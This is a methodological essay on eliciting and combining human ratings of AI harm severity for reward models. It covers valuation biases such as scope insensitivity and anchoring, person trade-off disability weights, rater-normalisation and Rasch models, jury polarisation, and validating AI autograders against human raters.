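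| Measure | Trained on order (%) | Trained on amounts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Same, improvements in substance only | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| Same, improvements in style only | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8 | 5.9 |

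Training on amounts barely changed how often the model favoured the better answer, but it shifted the successes from style towards substance, as the method is meant to do. However, the differences are small, and Whitfill and Slocum report no significance tests for them. The differences also depend on how far the model is allowed to drift from its starting point. With a looser limit, the first row became 50 percent against 65 percent, and with a tighter one both methods scored 34 percent.

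Nobody in these experiments paid anything, and most of the prompts concerned answer quality rather than harm. A labeler who can value a missing list of data structures may find it much harder to value a recipe for nerve gas.

### Does $5 mean five times as much as $1?

Whitfill and Slocum prefer money to a rating scale because "$5 is really worth 5 times more than $1." That ratio holds for money, but to train a reward model, it must also hold for the labeler's judgment, so that an improvement they value at $5 is five times as important to them as one they value at $1.

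Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, examine contingent valuation, a survey method in which economists ask people what they would pay for a public good such as a clean lake. They argue that someone who answers $50 is expressing how strongly they feel about lakes, much as they would by choosing 5 on a scale from 0 to 6, rather than consulting a stable set of preferences that would tell them what two lakes are worth.

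In one study, 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum judged some of 37 public issues. Some visitors said what they would pay towards a solution, and others rated the issue's importance, their support for action or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. The average payments put the issues in much the same order as the average ratings did, with correlations from .76 to .84. But the payments were noisier, with differences between issues accounting for only 4 percent of the variance, compared with 8 to 16 percent for the ratings.

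The more serious evidence is scope insensitivity, meaning that people's answers hardly change with the size of the problem. In one survey, people said what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds out of oil ponds. Those told that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year offered $80 on average, those told 20,000 offered $78, and those told 200,000 offered $88.

Kahneman and colleagues collect several such results. As with the crime ratings, an exponent of 1 would mean that payments rose in proportion to the quantity.

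| What people would pay for | Increase in quantity | Increase in payment | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving birds from oil ponds | 100 times | 10% | 0.02 |
| Protecting wilderness areas | 57 times | 28% | 0.06 |
| Preventing non-fatal road injuries | 3 times | 29% | 0.23 |
| Reducing a risk from chlorinated water | about 600 times | 4 times | 0.22 |

They explain the bird survey by supposing that people imagine one exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers and choose a payment based on how strongly they feel about it, so the number of birds has little effect. A harm rater who reads a plan to contaminate a reservoir might similarly picture one sick child and give almost the same answer for 50 victims as for 5,000.

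People pay more attention to quantity when they judge several quantities in a row, but they tend to add its effect to that of their feelings rather than multiplying them. In another study, participants judged declines in animal populations, and a larger decline raised contributions by about the same amount for popular and unpopular species. If contributions were proportional to the decline, and saving a tenth of a dolphin population were worth $10 and a tenth of a snail population $2, then saving half of each would be worth $50 and $10. The larger decline would add $40 for dolphins and only $8 for snails. Harm raters need to do the same multiplication whenever an output could injure many people, because total harm is the harm to each victim times the number of victims.

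### Answers that change with the surroundings

Dollar answers also depend on what else people are considering. Kahneman and two colleagues had 114 people set punitive damages for a fraud that cost a business $10 million, for a child's injury from a faulty safety cap, or for both. People who saw one case gave a median of $5 million for the fraud and $2 million for the injury. Among those who saw both, the medians were $0.5 million for the fraud and $2.5 million for the injury, and 75 percent awarded more for the injury. People who see only the fraud compare it with other frauds, so it seems more serious than it does next to a child's injury.

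A labeling project could produce the same reversal if it sorted outputs by topic, so that one group of raters saw only scams and another saw only injuries. Raters who compare different kinds of harm on the same screen can take the difference into account. Kahneman and colleagues likewise think that judgments made in a broad context are more likely to be stable and rational, provided somebody chooses the context impartially.

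A shared budget also provides context, but it can change answers drastically. In one survey, people said they would pay $85 to protect the Alaskan coast from oil spills when asked about that alone. When they first named a sum for a broad set of environmental programmes and then divided it up, they gave the coast $0.29. A project that asks raters to divide $100 among a batch of harmful outputs would therefore learn what share they give each output within that batch, but little about the value they would give it in another context.

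### Anchors on stated payments

Anchoring also affects how much people say they would pay. In another survey, visitors to the science museum first said whether they would pay a given amount to save 50,000 seabirds a year, then stated the most they would pay. That maximum averaged about $20 when the given amount was $5, and $143 when it was $400.

That result is unusually large. *Anchoring in Economics*, by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, pooled 53 studies of anchoring in the prices people say they would pay or accept, and the seabird survey was an extreme outlier. The average correlation between the anchor and the stated price was 0.27, so the anchor accounted for about 7 percent of the variance. Correlations varied widely across studies, averaging 0.21 for openly random anchors, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, and 0.42 for anchors with some relevance to the item.

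Real payments may not solve the problem. Li and colleagues found no discernible effect of financial incentives after accounting for other differences between studies.

### The defence of valuation surveys

Many economists blame these failures on poor surveys. According to Kahneman and colleagues, who disagree, these economists argue that people may reasonably pay little for a second clean lake because the first one already gives them somewhere to swim, or because paying for the first leaves them with less money. Defenders of these surveys, such as Michael Hanemann, recommend asking people how they would vote on a programme that would cost their household a stated sum. Voting is a familiar task, and answers to such questions have often predicted real votes fairly well. Both sides agree that answers to a valid survey must be adequately sensitive to scope.

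Kahneman and colleagues reply that the payments are too small for people to be running out of money, and that reminding people of substitutes hardly changes their answers. They accept that a survey can predict a vote, but only a vote with the same wording and context. The stated cost can also anchor people's answers. In the museum survey, estimates based on yes/no answers were two to four times as high as those based on open-ended answers, depending on the statistical method.

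The defenders are right that design matters, since payments rose fourfold in the drinking water survey and hardly at all in the bird survey. But a fourfold increase for a risk 600 times as large is still severe compression. The argument about substitutes is also much weaker for harm ratings, because someone who already has one lake may gain little from a second, but a poisoning is no less bad for its victim when 99 other people have been poisoned.

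The two sides also disagree about whether people would really pay what they say they would. Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found no major difference between stated and real payments, while Kahneman and colleagues report that people substantially overstate what they would pay. A constant overstatement would not affect training, but if people overstate more for moral causes than for better prose, harms would look too costly relative to style. Nobody has tested AI labelers for this.

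### Counting people instead of dollars

A developer can avoid using money by asking raters to trade one harm against another. Health researchers have used such questions for decades to compare illnesses. The largest project, the Global Burden of Disease study, estimates how much health people lose to hundreds of diseases and injuries. It gives each non-fatal condition a disability weight from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). Ten people who live for a year with a condition weighted 0.1 together lose the equivalent of one year of life.

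A panel of ten health experts judged 483 conditions for the 1996 weights, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*. The panel relied partly on person trade-offs, which ask how many people with one condition would match a given number with another. Critics objected to the small panel and to the method. Haagsma and Charalampous (2024) note in *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* that the task is complex and that critics regard its validity and reliability as limited.

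The researchers therefore asked many more people simpler questions. In *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (2012), Salomon, Vos and colleagues surveyed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 online. Participants read short descriptions of two people with different health problems and said who was healthier. The surveys covered 220 conditions. Results from each survey correlated at 0.9 or higher with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75.

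A statistical model turned the choices into distances between conditions, much as the Bradley–Terry model does, but these distances did not show how any condition compared with death. Some online participants therefore also answered population-equivalence questions about 30 of the conditions.

Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, used a version that asked participants which of two health programmes did more good. One saved 1,000 people from an illness that kills quickly. The other saved between 1,500 and 10,000 people from a lifelong but non-fatal problem.

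If the two programmes do equal good when the second one helps N people, the weight of the non-fatal problem is

weight = 1,000 / N.

If the two programmes have equal benefit when N is 5,000, the weight is 0.2. Each participant chooses between the programmes at only one value of N, so researchers look for the value at which about half choose each. Salomon and colleagues then fitted a line relating these answers to the distances from the paired comparisons, and used it to place all 220 conditions on the scale from 0 to 1.

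The resulting weights run from less than 0.01 for mild anaemia to 0.76 for acute schizophrenia, a ratio of more than 76 to 1.

### Where the weights are fragile

The trade-off questions worked less well when Haagsma and colleagues repeated the survey with 30,660 people in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. The paired comparisons were fairly consistent. Participants who saw the same pair twice gave the same answer about 75 percent of the time, and results from the four countries correlated closely.

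But the number of people helped had little effect on the trade-offs. When the second programme helped 10,000 people instead of 1,500, the share of participants who chose it rose by only 12 percentage points among the least educated and 19 among the most educated. The severity of the condition also mattered less than the researchers had expected.

Such a small increase makes the halfway point hard to locate. Suppose 45 percent choose the second programme at 1,500 people and 60 percent at 10,000. If the share rises evenly with the logarithm of the number, half would choose it at about 2,800 people, which gives a weight of 0.35. If both shares were 3 points lower, the halfway point would be about 4,100 people and the weight would be 0.24.

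Haagsma and colleagues suspect that many people answered at random, which pushes every share towards 50 percent. Scope insensitivity would produce a similar pattern. A developer can reduce random answers with attention checks and better pay, but attentive people may still ignore the numbers.

The researchers decided not to use these trade-offs. For the next set of global weights, *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) pooled the comparisons from both surveys but took trade-offs only from the earlier one. Haagsma and Charalampous later surveyed 3,994 Dutch people without asking any trade-off questions, and used the 2013 weights to set the scale. In all these weights, the number of cases of deafness that equals a death therefore depends on the trade-offs made by one group of online volunteers, 93 percent of whom had a higher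 education, even though more than 60,000 people contributed comparisons.

The weights also depend on how the researchers describe a condition. After they added social isolation to the description of complete hearing loss, its weight rose from 0.033 to 0.215. The weight for a treated spinal injury below the neck rose from 0.047 to 0.296 after the description mentioned incontinence. This sensitivity to wording is another reason to give raters of AI outputs a specific scenario.

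Even the word "healthier" affects the result. In the European survey, profound intellectual disability had a lower weight than back pain, possibly because participants did not think of a disability as an illness. Researchers asking about AI harms should tell raters whether to judge injury, suffering or everything that makes a person's life worse.

### A trade-off question for AI harms

A question for AI raters could describe two faults in a model and state who would suffer from each.

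> A developer has time to fix only one of two faults in a chatbot. If Fault A remains, 10 people will follow bad advice about cleaning products, and each will spend a month in hospital before recovering fully. If Fault B remains, 300 people will each lose $2,000 to a scam that the chatbot helped write, and none will get the money back. Which fault should the developer fix?

Each rater would see 30, 100, 300, 1,000 or 3,000 scam victims, with the number chosen at random. Randomizing doesn't prevent anchoring, but it keeps one number from pulling everyone's answers in the same direction. If half the raters choose to fix Fault B when it has 400 victims, then 400 scams are as bad as 10 hospital stays, so one stay is as bad as 40 scams. Raters with different personal scales for severity can still agree on this answer, because it is based on numbers of people.

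A developer can check whether the answers are consistent by adding a third harm, such as a death, and asking about all three pairs. The trade-off between the first and third harms should equal the trade-off between the first and second multiplied by the trade-off between the second and third. The figures below are invented.

| Question | Answer from raters | Adjusted answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many scams are as bad as one hospital stay? | 40 | 21 |
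| How many hospital stays are as bad as one death? | 50 | 27 |
| How many scams are as bad as one death? | 300 | 565 |

The first two answers imply that a death is as bad as 40 × 50 = 2,000 scams, but raters who compared the two directly said 300. A penalty for deadly advice would be almost seven times as high if it were based on the first two answers instead of the direct comparison. The adjusted answers spread the discrepancy evenly over the three questions on a logarithmic scale, so the first two multiply to give the third, apart from rounding. With a gap this large, though, the developer should find out whether raters misunderstood a question before using the adjusted answers.

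Raters can pass this check and still compress their answers. Suppose the true trade-offs were 1,600, 2,500 and 4 million, and raters reported the square roots, 40, 50 and 2,000. These answers would pass because 40 times 50 is 2,000. To detect compression, the developer can ask a separate group of raters about 100 victims of Fault A instead of 10. The number of scams that balances the harm should rise tenfold, from 400 to 4,000. If it rises only to 1,000, the raters are responding far too weakly to the number of people in hospital.

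Some raters will think that no number of scams is as bad as a death, and will choose to prevent the death every time. Their trade-offs are infinite, so there is no finite average across all raters. The median is still finite if these raters are a minority, but if they are the majority, the developer can't derive a penalty from it. A separate rule against deadly outputs would represent their view better than a very large penalty.

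## Combining the ratings and testing their reliability

Raters still use numbers differently even when they have a carefully worded question and a shared unit. A developer can correct some of these differences when combining several people's ratings into one number for each output, but every correction assumes something about what the raters have in common.

### Adjusting each rater's numbers

One simple correction divides a rater's numbers by their standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum did with dollar amounts. The table applies this correction, and two that use base-10 logarithms, to the three invented raters' numbers for W, X, Y and Z. The severities of W, X, Y and Z are 1, 10, 100 and 1,000.

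| Correction | Raters A and B (W, X, Y, Z) | Rater C (W, X, Y, Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers divided by their standard deviation | 0.002, 0.02, 0.24, 2.39 | 0.08, 0.26, 0.83, 2.61 |
| Centred logarithms | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | −0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.75 |
| Standardised logarithms | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

Dividing each person's ratings by their standard deviation makes A's and B's ratings identical, because B's standard deviation is 50 times A's. But C still rates Z only about 32 times as high as W, since dividing all of a person's ratings by the same number doesn't change their ratios.

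Centring subtracts the average of a rater's logarithms from each logarithm. This also removes B's unit and makes the difference in compression easy to see, because C's steps are half as long as A's. Standardising then divides each rater's centred logarithms by their standard deviation, which gives all three raters the same numbers.

The developer still has to decide how far to stretch this common scale. Z is 1,000 times as bad as W if the scale uses A's spread, 32 times as bad if it uses C's, and 316 times as bad if it uses the average of the three raters' spreads. The ratings don't show which figure is right, so the developer needs other evidence, such as how the same people rate harms that differ only in the number of deaths.

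Centring also works only if every rater's batch has the same average severity. If A rates only W and X, and B rates only Y and Z, both sets of centred logarithms are −0.5 and 0.5. W then ties with Y, although Y is 100 times as severe. Normalising each topic separately has the same effect. According to *Cheap IR Evaluation*, researchers who collect open-ended relevance scores usually do this, which rules out direct comparisons between topics. A developer who did it with harm ratings could give the worst insult the same score as the worst weapon recipe.

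Ratings of zero cause trouble because zero has no logarithm. Some analysts first add a small constant to every rating, but the choice of constant changes the gap between harmless and harmful outputs. Adding 1 puts an output rated 1 0.3 log units above a harmless one, while adding 0.01 puts it 2 units above. It is safer to ask raters separately whether an output is harmful at all, and to take logarithms only of the positive ratings.

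*How do you feel?* (Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues, 2023) could not use logarithms because its scale included negative numbers. Participants judged a fictional platform's decisions about 40 tweets, using any positive number for agreement and any negative number for disagreement. The researchers divided each person's numbers by that person's largest one and multiplied by 100, which preserves both the zero and the ratios. These participants agreed with one another significantly more closely than others who used a 100-level scale. The result is encouraging for open-ended numbers, at least after rescaling removes each rater's private units. However, a single typing error can distort a rater's whole scale. If A entered 10,000 for Z by mistake, all of A's other ratings would shrink to a tenth of their proper size.

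### Mean, median or geometric mean

Different kinds of average give very different results for the uncorrected numbers. The geometric mean, in the last column, is the average of their logarithms, converted back into an ordinary number.

| Output | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 17 | 1 | 3.7 |
| X | 171 | 10 | 25 |
| Y | 1,703 | 100 | 171 |
| Z | 17,011 | 1,000 | 1,165 |
| Ratio of Z to W | 981 | 1,000 | 316 |

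The mean is just over a third of B's rating. It gives nearly the right ratio only because B, who has the largest unit, happens not to compress the ratio. The median is always A's rating, but if two more raters like C joined the panel, it would become C's. The geometric mean is more predictable because each rater's unit raises or lowers all four results by the same factor, and its exponent is the average of the raters' exponents, here 0.83. No single rater dominates, but compression by any of them still reduces the ratio.

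Taking the logarithms of dollar awards can make them distinguish cases almost as well as ratings on a bounded scale do. In the jury experiment reported in *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman had 3,048 people in Phoenix, Arizona, set punitive damages or rate the deserved punishment from 0 to 8. Differences between the cases explained only 1 percent of the variance in individual dollar awards, but 31 percent of the variance in their logarithms and 34 percent of the variance in punishment ratings.

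The geometric mean is less suitable when raters share a unit but expect different consequences. Suppose two raters think an output would injure 10 people and a third thinks it would injure 1,000. The median is 10, the geometric mean is 46 and the ordinary mean is 340. If each rater is equally likely to be right, the expected number of injuries is 340. A developer should therefore remove differences in units first, then use the ordinary mean if the remaining differences are about what would happen.

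### Estimating raters and outputs together

Category ratings have no unit to divide out, but some raters still need more convincing than others before they choose a high level. The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, estimates this tendency and the severity of the items at the same time. For hate speech, the equation is

log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τₖ,

where log is the natural logarithm and P(k) is the probability that a rater chooses level k. The comment's hatefulness is θ, and δ is how much hatefulness the question calls for. The rater's threshold is α, and τₖ is the extra amount needed to move from level k − 1 to level k. The literature calls α the rater's "severity", but a rater with a high α is slower to call anything hateful.

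Suppose θ is 2, δ is 0.5 and τₖ is 1. A rater with a threshold α of 0 chooses the higher of the two levels 62 percent of the time, while a rater with a threshold of 1 chooses it 38 percent of the time. A high rating from the second rater is therefore stronger evidence that the comment is hateful. A program searches for the values of θ, δ, α and τ that make the observed ratings most probable.

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, used this model to build a scale that runs from supportive speech to calls for genocide. They had 11,143 crowd workers rate a total of 50,070 comments by answering ten questions about each one, on topics such as respect, insult and violence. The resulting scores had a reliability of .94, high enough to distinguish five or six levels of hatefulness. The estimates of raters' thresholds were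 equally reliable, so raters differed in strictness in a stable, measurable way.

The model can also reveal levels that raters do not use as intended. Adding levels at the severe end of a scale does not help if raters don't use them in order. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) reports that the five levels of the genocide question worked poorly for human raters, and that the scale's builders merged them into two. The violence and dehumanisation questions also ended up with two levels.

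*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* provides one of the few direct measurements of how much raters of AI harms differ. It fits a similar model to 82,256 harm ratings, with a separate term for every rater and every prompt. The standard deviation is 0.60 for the rater terms and 1.52 for the prompt terms. A rater one standard deviation above average therefore has about 3.3 times the odds of calling the same answer harmful as a rater one standard deviation below average. This figure is approximate because the fitting procedure did not fully converge and the study had fewer than 30 raters.

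Giving each rater one threshold is like giving each rater one private unit, in that it corrects a general tendency to rate high or low. It can't correct rater E, who gave the four outputs 0, 0, 1 and 3 where rater D gave 1, 2, 3 and 4. A graded response model can, if the developer fits separate values for each rater:

P(rating ≥ k) = σ(a × (θ − bₖ)),

where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model, a is how sharply the rater's ratings rise with severity, and bₖ is the severity at which the rater has an even chance of choosing level k or higher. On a 0–4 scale, this means estimating five values for each rater instead of one, so every rater has to judge many more items.

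Even this assumes that each person is equally strict about every topic. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) instead fits a separate Rasch model to comments about each of eight social groups, so each annotator gets eight estimates of how readily they see hate. A harm rater might likewise be strict about privacy and lenient about drugs.

Differences between these models' scores are meaningful, but ratios are not. Kennedy and colleagues compare their scale to temperature. A comment that scores 4 is not twice as hateful as one that scores 2, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A developer who wants penalties proportional to harm still has to convert the scores into amounts of harm.

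### Linking raters through shared outputs

Suppose rater A judges only outputs W and X, at 1 and 10, and rater B judges only outputs Y and Z, at 5,000 and 50,000. B might use numbers 50 times as large as A's for the same harm, or might use the same scale as A and have seen far worse outputs. The ratings fit both explanations equally well, so a developer can't use any statistical model to tell which is right. If B also rates X, at 500, B's numbers must be 50 times as large as A's, because A rated X at 10. If the raters share no outputs, the developer has to rely on random assignment of outputs to raters.

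A developer can compare two raters' units using one output that both have rated, but comparing their exponents takes at least two such outputs of different severity. In practice the developer needs several, because each rating contains some random error.

The developer can also compare raters who share no outputs. If A and B share one output, and B and C share another, the developer can compare A with C through B. But errors build up as these chains get longer. If each comparison is typically wrong by a factor of 1.6, a chain of ten is typically wrong by a factor of about 4.4.

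Kennedy and colleagues kept the chains linking their workers short by using a common reference set. Each worker rated 26 comments, including six from the reference set that represented different levels of hatefulness. The other 20 came in groups of four, and each group went to four workers. This design linked all the workers and ensured that nobody saw only mild or only extreme comments. Nearly a quarter of the ratings went to reference comments, but a project that employs the same raters for months could use a much smaller share. If each person rated 3,000 outputs, 30 shared ones would be only 1 percent of the work.

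### Repeat ratings and larger panels

The simplest reliability test is to have people rate some outputs again in a later session, without telling them which ones. If one person's two ratings of an output differ about as much as two people's ratings do, most of the disagreement between people is probably noise. If people repeat their own ratings closely but differ from one another, it is more likely that they use the scale differently or hold different opinions.

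A developer can test a panel's average with a split-half correlation, as Hada and colleagues did for offensive comments. The usual formula for the effect of adding raters is

reliability of m raters = m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where r is the reliability of a single rater. If r is .30, three raters reach .56, ten reach .81 and twenty reach .90.

The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent and that the developer uses the mean, so reliability is worth measuring at several panel sizes. In the simulated punitive-damages juries, for example, the correlation for dollar awards rose from .42 with 12 people to .80 with 30, while the formula predicts .64. This is probably because each verdict was a median, and extreme awards affect the median of a larger group much less.

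Correlations also miss some differences that matter for training. If a second panel rates every output twice as high as the first, the two sets of ratings are still perfectly correlated. A developer who bases penalties on the size of the ratings should therefore compare their sizes too, preferably on a logarithmic scale so that a few enormous ratings don't dominate the comparison.

Reliable ratings can still be wrong, since raters may share an anchor or compress their ratings to the same degree. Kennedy and colleagues similarly say that several raters may agree on a biased judgment. They also argue that disagreement is not always a fault, because two people with very different thresholds should give the same comment different ratings.

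### Whether higher scores go with worse harm

A reliability test does not show whether each step up the scale stands for worse harm. Mishra and colleagues at Google designed their responsiveness metrics to measure this for individual raters or groups. The metrics require a reference that sorts items into safe and unsafe. Trained raters who follow written guidelines can supply it, or the developer can derive it from the scores of crowd raters outside the group under test.

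Monotonic precision area measures whether higher scores consistently mark items that are more likely to be unsafe. On a 0–4 scale it is

(1/6) × Σₛ Σᵢ₍ᵢ﹤ₛ₎ [p(s) − max(p(0), …, p(i))],

where p(s) is the share of items with score s that the reference calls unsafe. Each score earns credit for how far its share exceeds the highest share found up to each lower score. If the shares for scores 0 to 4 are 10, 20, 50, 50 and 90 percent, the credits are 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.7 and 2.3, and the result is 3.8 / 6, or 0.63. The flat step from 2 to 3 lowers it. Negative totals count as zero.

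Weighted recall area measures whether raters separate unsafe items from safe ones:

Σₛ P(score = s | unsafe) × P(score < s | safe).

This is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Mishra and colleagues combine the two metrics with a harmonic mean, which is low if either metric is low.

Mishra and colleagues first applied the metrics to harm ratings of 1,000 AI-generated images, grouping the raters by ethnicity, age and gender. When the reference ratings came from trained raters, groups of Latinx and East Asian raters had the lowest monotonic precision. These groups distinguished safe from unsafe images about as well as the others did, but their intermediate scores followed the trained raters' guidelines less closely. When the reference ratings came from the rest of the crowd, groups of Black raters scored lowest on both metrics.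 Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd as a whole may miss harms that historically marginalised people notice, and that the guidelines may cover those harms better.

The other dataset contains 107,620 online comments that people rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Measured against the rest of the crowd, monotonic precision was lower in groups of LGBTQ+ raters and groups for whom religion was important. Groups aged 18 to 24 had the highest combined scores, perhaps because they knew the slang of the websites the comments came from. In this dataset, Kendall's tau, a common measure of how well two orderings agree, closely followed weighted recall but had almost no relation to monotonic precision, so a developer who checked only such a measure would miss the flat or reversed steps.

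Mishra and colleagues warn against using the metrics to exclude groups with low scores. Black raters' apparent lack of responsiveness, for example, depended on who supplied the reference. They recommend using the metrics to find where groups differ, examine the items responsible and account for those differences in training. They also suggest selecting the most responsive raters within every group. Even this favours people whose views of harm match the reference, so a developer should check whether a different reference would select the same people.

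Unlike a graded response model, the metrics don't place everyone's perceptions on one common scale, which would make a group's different view of harm look like error. But a safe-or-unsafe reference doesn't indicate how many times worse one harm is than another, so raters can score well on both metrics and still compress large differences in severity.

### Noise and real disagreement

Li and colleagues studied disagreement directly in *PluriHarms* by having 100 people each rate the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They chose borderline prompts, such as one asking which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents, so people probably disagreed more than they would about an ordinary batch.

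Features of the prompts, such as the type of harm and the values at stake, explained 27 percent of the variance in ratings. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2 percent, or 7 percent when the analysis included combinations of traits. People with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, and those who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower ones. These effects are too small for a developer to predict a person's rating from their demographic group.

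A person's own ratings predict their other ratings better than the group's average ratings do. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 predict a person's ratings of 50 prompts after showing it ratings of the other 100. Its predictions were off by an average of 19.6 points when it saw that person's own ratings and 25.4 points when it saw everyone's average ratings. The person's own ratings would not have helped in this way if all disagreement were random noise.

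The improvement may come from the model learning that some people rate everything high, rather than from learning how their values differ. A developer could test this by subtracting each person's average from their ratings and checking how much of the improvement remains. Li and colleagues do find small effects that this habit cannot explain. For example, the weight people gave to harm to children varied with their political affiliation. The remaining error of almost 20 points could be noise in the ratings, or it could be disagreement between people that the model failed to learn. Separating the two would require repeat ratings by the same people.

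Written comments can reveal that raters also disagree because they interpret the same item differently. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,372 comments from the 637 people who rated the AI-generated images. One image came from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping". Some raters saw a man covered in blood, while others pointed out that the description called it paint. Other comments mentioned distorted faces and poor image quality, so a high harm score may partly reflect a badly drawn picture.

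A developer can resolve the disagreement about the paint by telling raters whether to judge the image alone or together with its prompt. But better instructions won't settle whether a leaked medical record is worse than a broken finger. For such cases the developer should keep the individual ratings, because an average of 50 might mean that everyone chose 50 or that half chose 0 and half chose 100, and those two results call for different decisions.

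### Whether discussion helps

Schkade and colleagues used 509 mock juries of six to test whether people correct one another's mistakes when they talk, as developers might hope raters would. (Exxon funded this experiment too.) Each juror watched a video about one of 15 injury cases and privately recorded either a dollar award or a punishment rating. The jury then had half an hour to reach a unanimous verdict. The jurors repeated the private judgment and the deliberation for the other measure, and most juries reached a verdict on both.

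| Cases, by size of award | Punishment, individuals | Punishment, juries | Median award, individuals | Median award, juries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest five | 5.06 | 5.36 | $750,000 | $3,700,000 |
| Middle five | 4.41 | 4.81 | $380,000 | $800,000 |
| Lowest five | 1.84 | 1.54 | $25,000 | $30,000 |

Discussion made high punishment ratings higher and low ones lower. Large awards rose about fivefold. The typical award in the mildest cases hardly changed, partly because many were already zero, but juries whose members started out lenient tended to award no more than the lowest amount any member had chosen before discussion. In about a fifth of cases, the jury awarded at least as much as the highest amount any juror had initially chosen.

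Psychologists call this pattern group polarisation. One explanation is that people mostly hear arguments for the side the group already favours. Another is that they shift their positions to look good compared with the rest of the group. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect that discussion will make harm ratings more accurate.

Averaging independent ratings would probably have been more reliable than using jury ratings. Differences between cases explained 34 percent of the variance in individual punishment ratings and 53 percent in jury ratings. According to the formula for adding raters, the average of six independent ratings should reach about 76 percent. For the logarithms of dollar awards, the figure was 54 percent for juries and should be about 73 percent for the average of six independent awards.

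Juries that settled on the same punishment rating did not share a dollar scale either. Among juries that chose a rating of 4, the middle 80 percent of awards ranged from $200,000 to $5 million. Six raters who agree on a number after discussion may have adopted a scale specific to their group.

The jurors in this experiment did not have to settle questions of fact, such as whether the instructions in an output would work, and discussion may still be useful for those. A developer who wants this benefit should collect separate ratings before and after the discussion instead of asking for a consensus.

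### Checking autograders against people

Developers often use human ratings to decide whether an autograder can replace the raters. *OpenSafeIntent* compared the severity scores of its autograder, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the average scores of the four students who rated the same answers. As a benchmark, the researchers measured how far each student's scores were from the average of the other three. A negative bias means the autograder rated harm too low.

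| Type of prompt | Autograder's average error | A student's average error | Autograder's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.38 | 0.36 | −0.29 |
| Benign | 0.17 | 0.27 | −0.08 |
| Dual-use | 0.78 | 0.56 | −0.71 |
| Malicious | 0.21 | 0.26 | −0.08 |

Overall, the autograder looks about as accurate as a student. But it rated answers to dual-use prompts, which have both harmless and harmful purposes, 0.71 points too low on a four-level scale. These prompts are the hardest to judge and the main subject of the benchmark, so the benchmark's figures for unsafe dual-use answers may be too low. The comparison also slightly favours the autograder, because the average of four people's ratings varies less by chance than the average of three.

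A single accuracy figure can be just as misleading when most answers are safe. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) reports high accuracy for an AI grader of harm in answers, but a much lower score when every severity level counts equally. Of the grader's 329 errors, 233 were false alarms, 76 were missed harms and 20 were answers correctly recognised as harmful but given the wrong level. A developer should report these errors separately, since missing a severe harm is usually much worse than flagging a harmless answer.

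The many-facet Rasch model allows a more detailed check. Sachdeva and Boudol placed nine language models on the human hate-speech scale. All nine had lower thresholds than the median human rater, so they called comments hateful more readily. Yet they were generally less likely than expected to choose high levels on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. A scale built from the models' ratings alone put comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a correlation of .92, but spaced the most severe questions differently.

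The models could agree with each other without using the rating levels sensibly. On the violence question, their agreement was high (.76 by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance), but the thresholds between the levels were out of order. Four of the weaker models became significantly stricter when Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions. Most of the models' thresholds shifted depending on which group a comment attacked, and all nine models judged comments about Muslims hateful more readily than the human scale predicted.

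Comparing autograders can reveal some of these differences, but not whether all the autograders are too lenient. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), 12 language models graded 977 school essays. The researchers got the same order from strictest to most lenient whether they compared the models' grades with human scores or with the models' own average, but only the human scores could show whether a model was stricter than people. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) criticises chatbot rankings for treating judges' ratings as direct measures of quality, and argues for estimating each judge's strictness as well as quality.

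Human ratings are a poor standard, though, if they contain the fault the developer is looking for. An autograder trained on rater C's numbers will learn C's square roots, and testing it against more of C's ratings won't reveal the error. Prejudice can pass into a model in the same way, as the title of *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* indicates. Kennedy and colleagues gave their classifier each rater's estimated threshold as an extra input, so that it can learn how hateful a comment is separately from how strict its raters were. This helps with differences between raters, but not with a fault that nearly all of them share.

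To find a shared fault, the developer can test the autograder on pairs of outputs that are identical except that one would injure 10 people and the other 1,000. If every injury counts equally, the autograder's severity for the second output should be 100 times as high. If it is only 10 times as high, the autograder compresses as much as rater C, even if it agrees closely with people.
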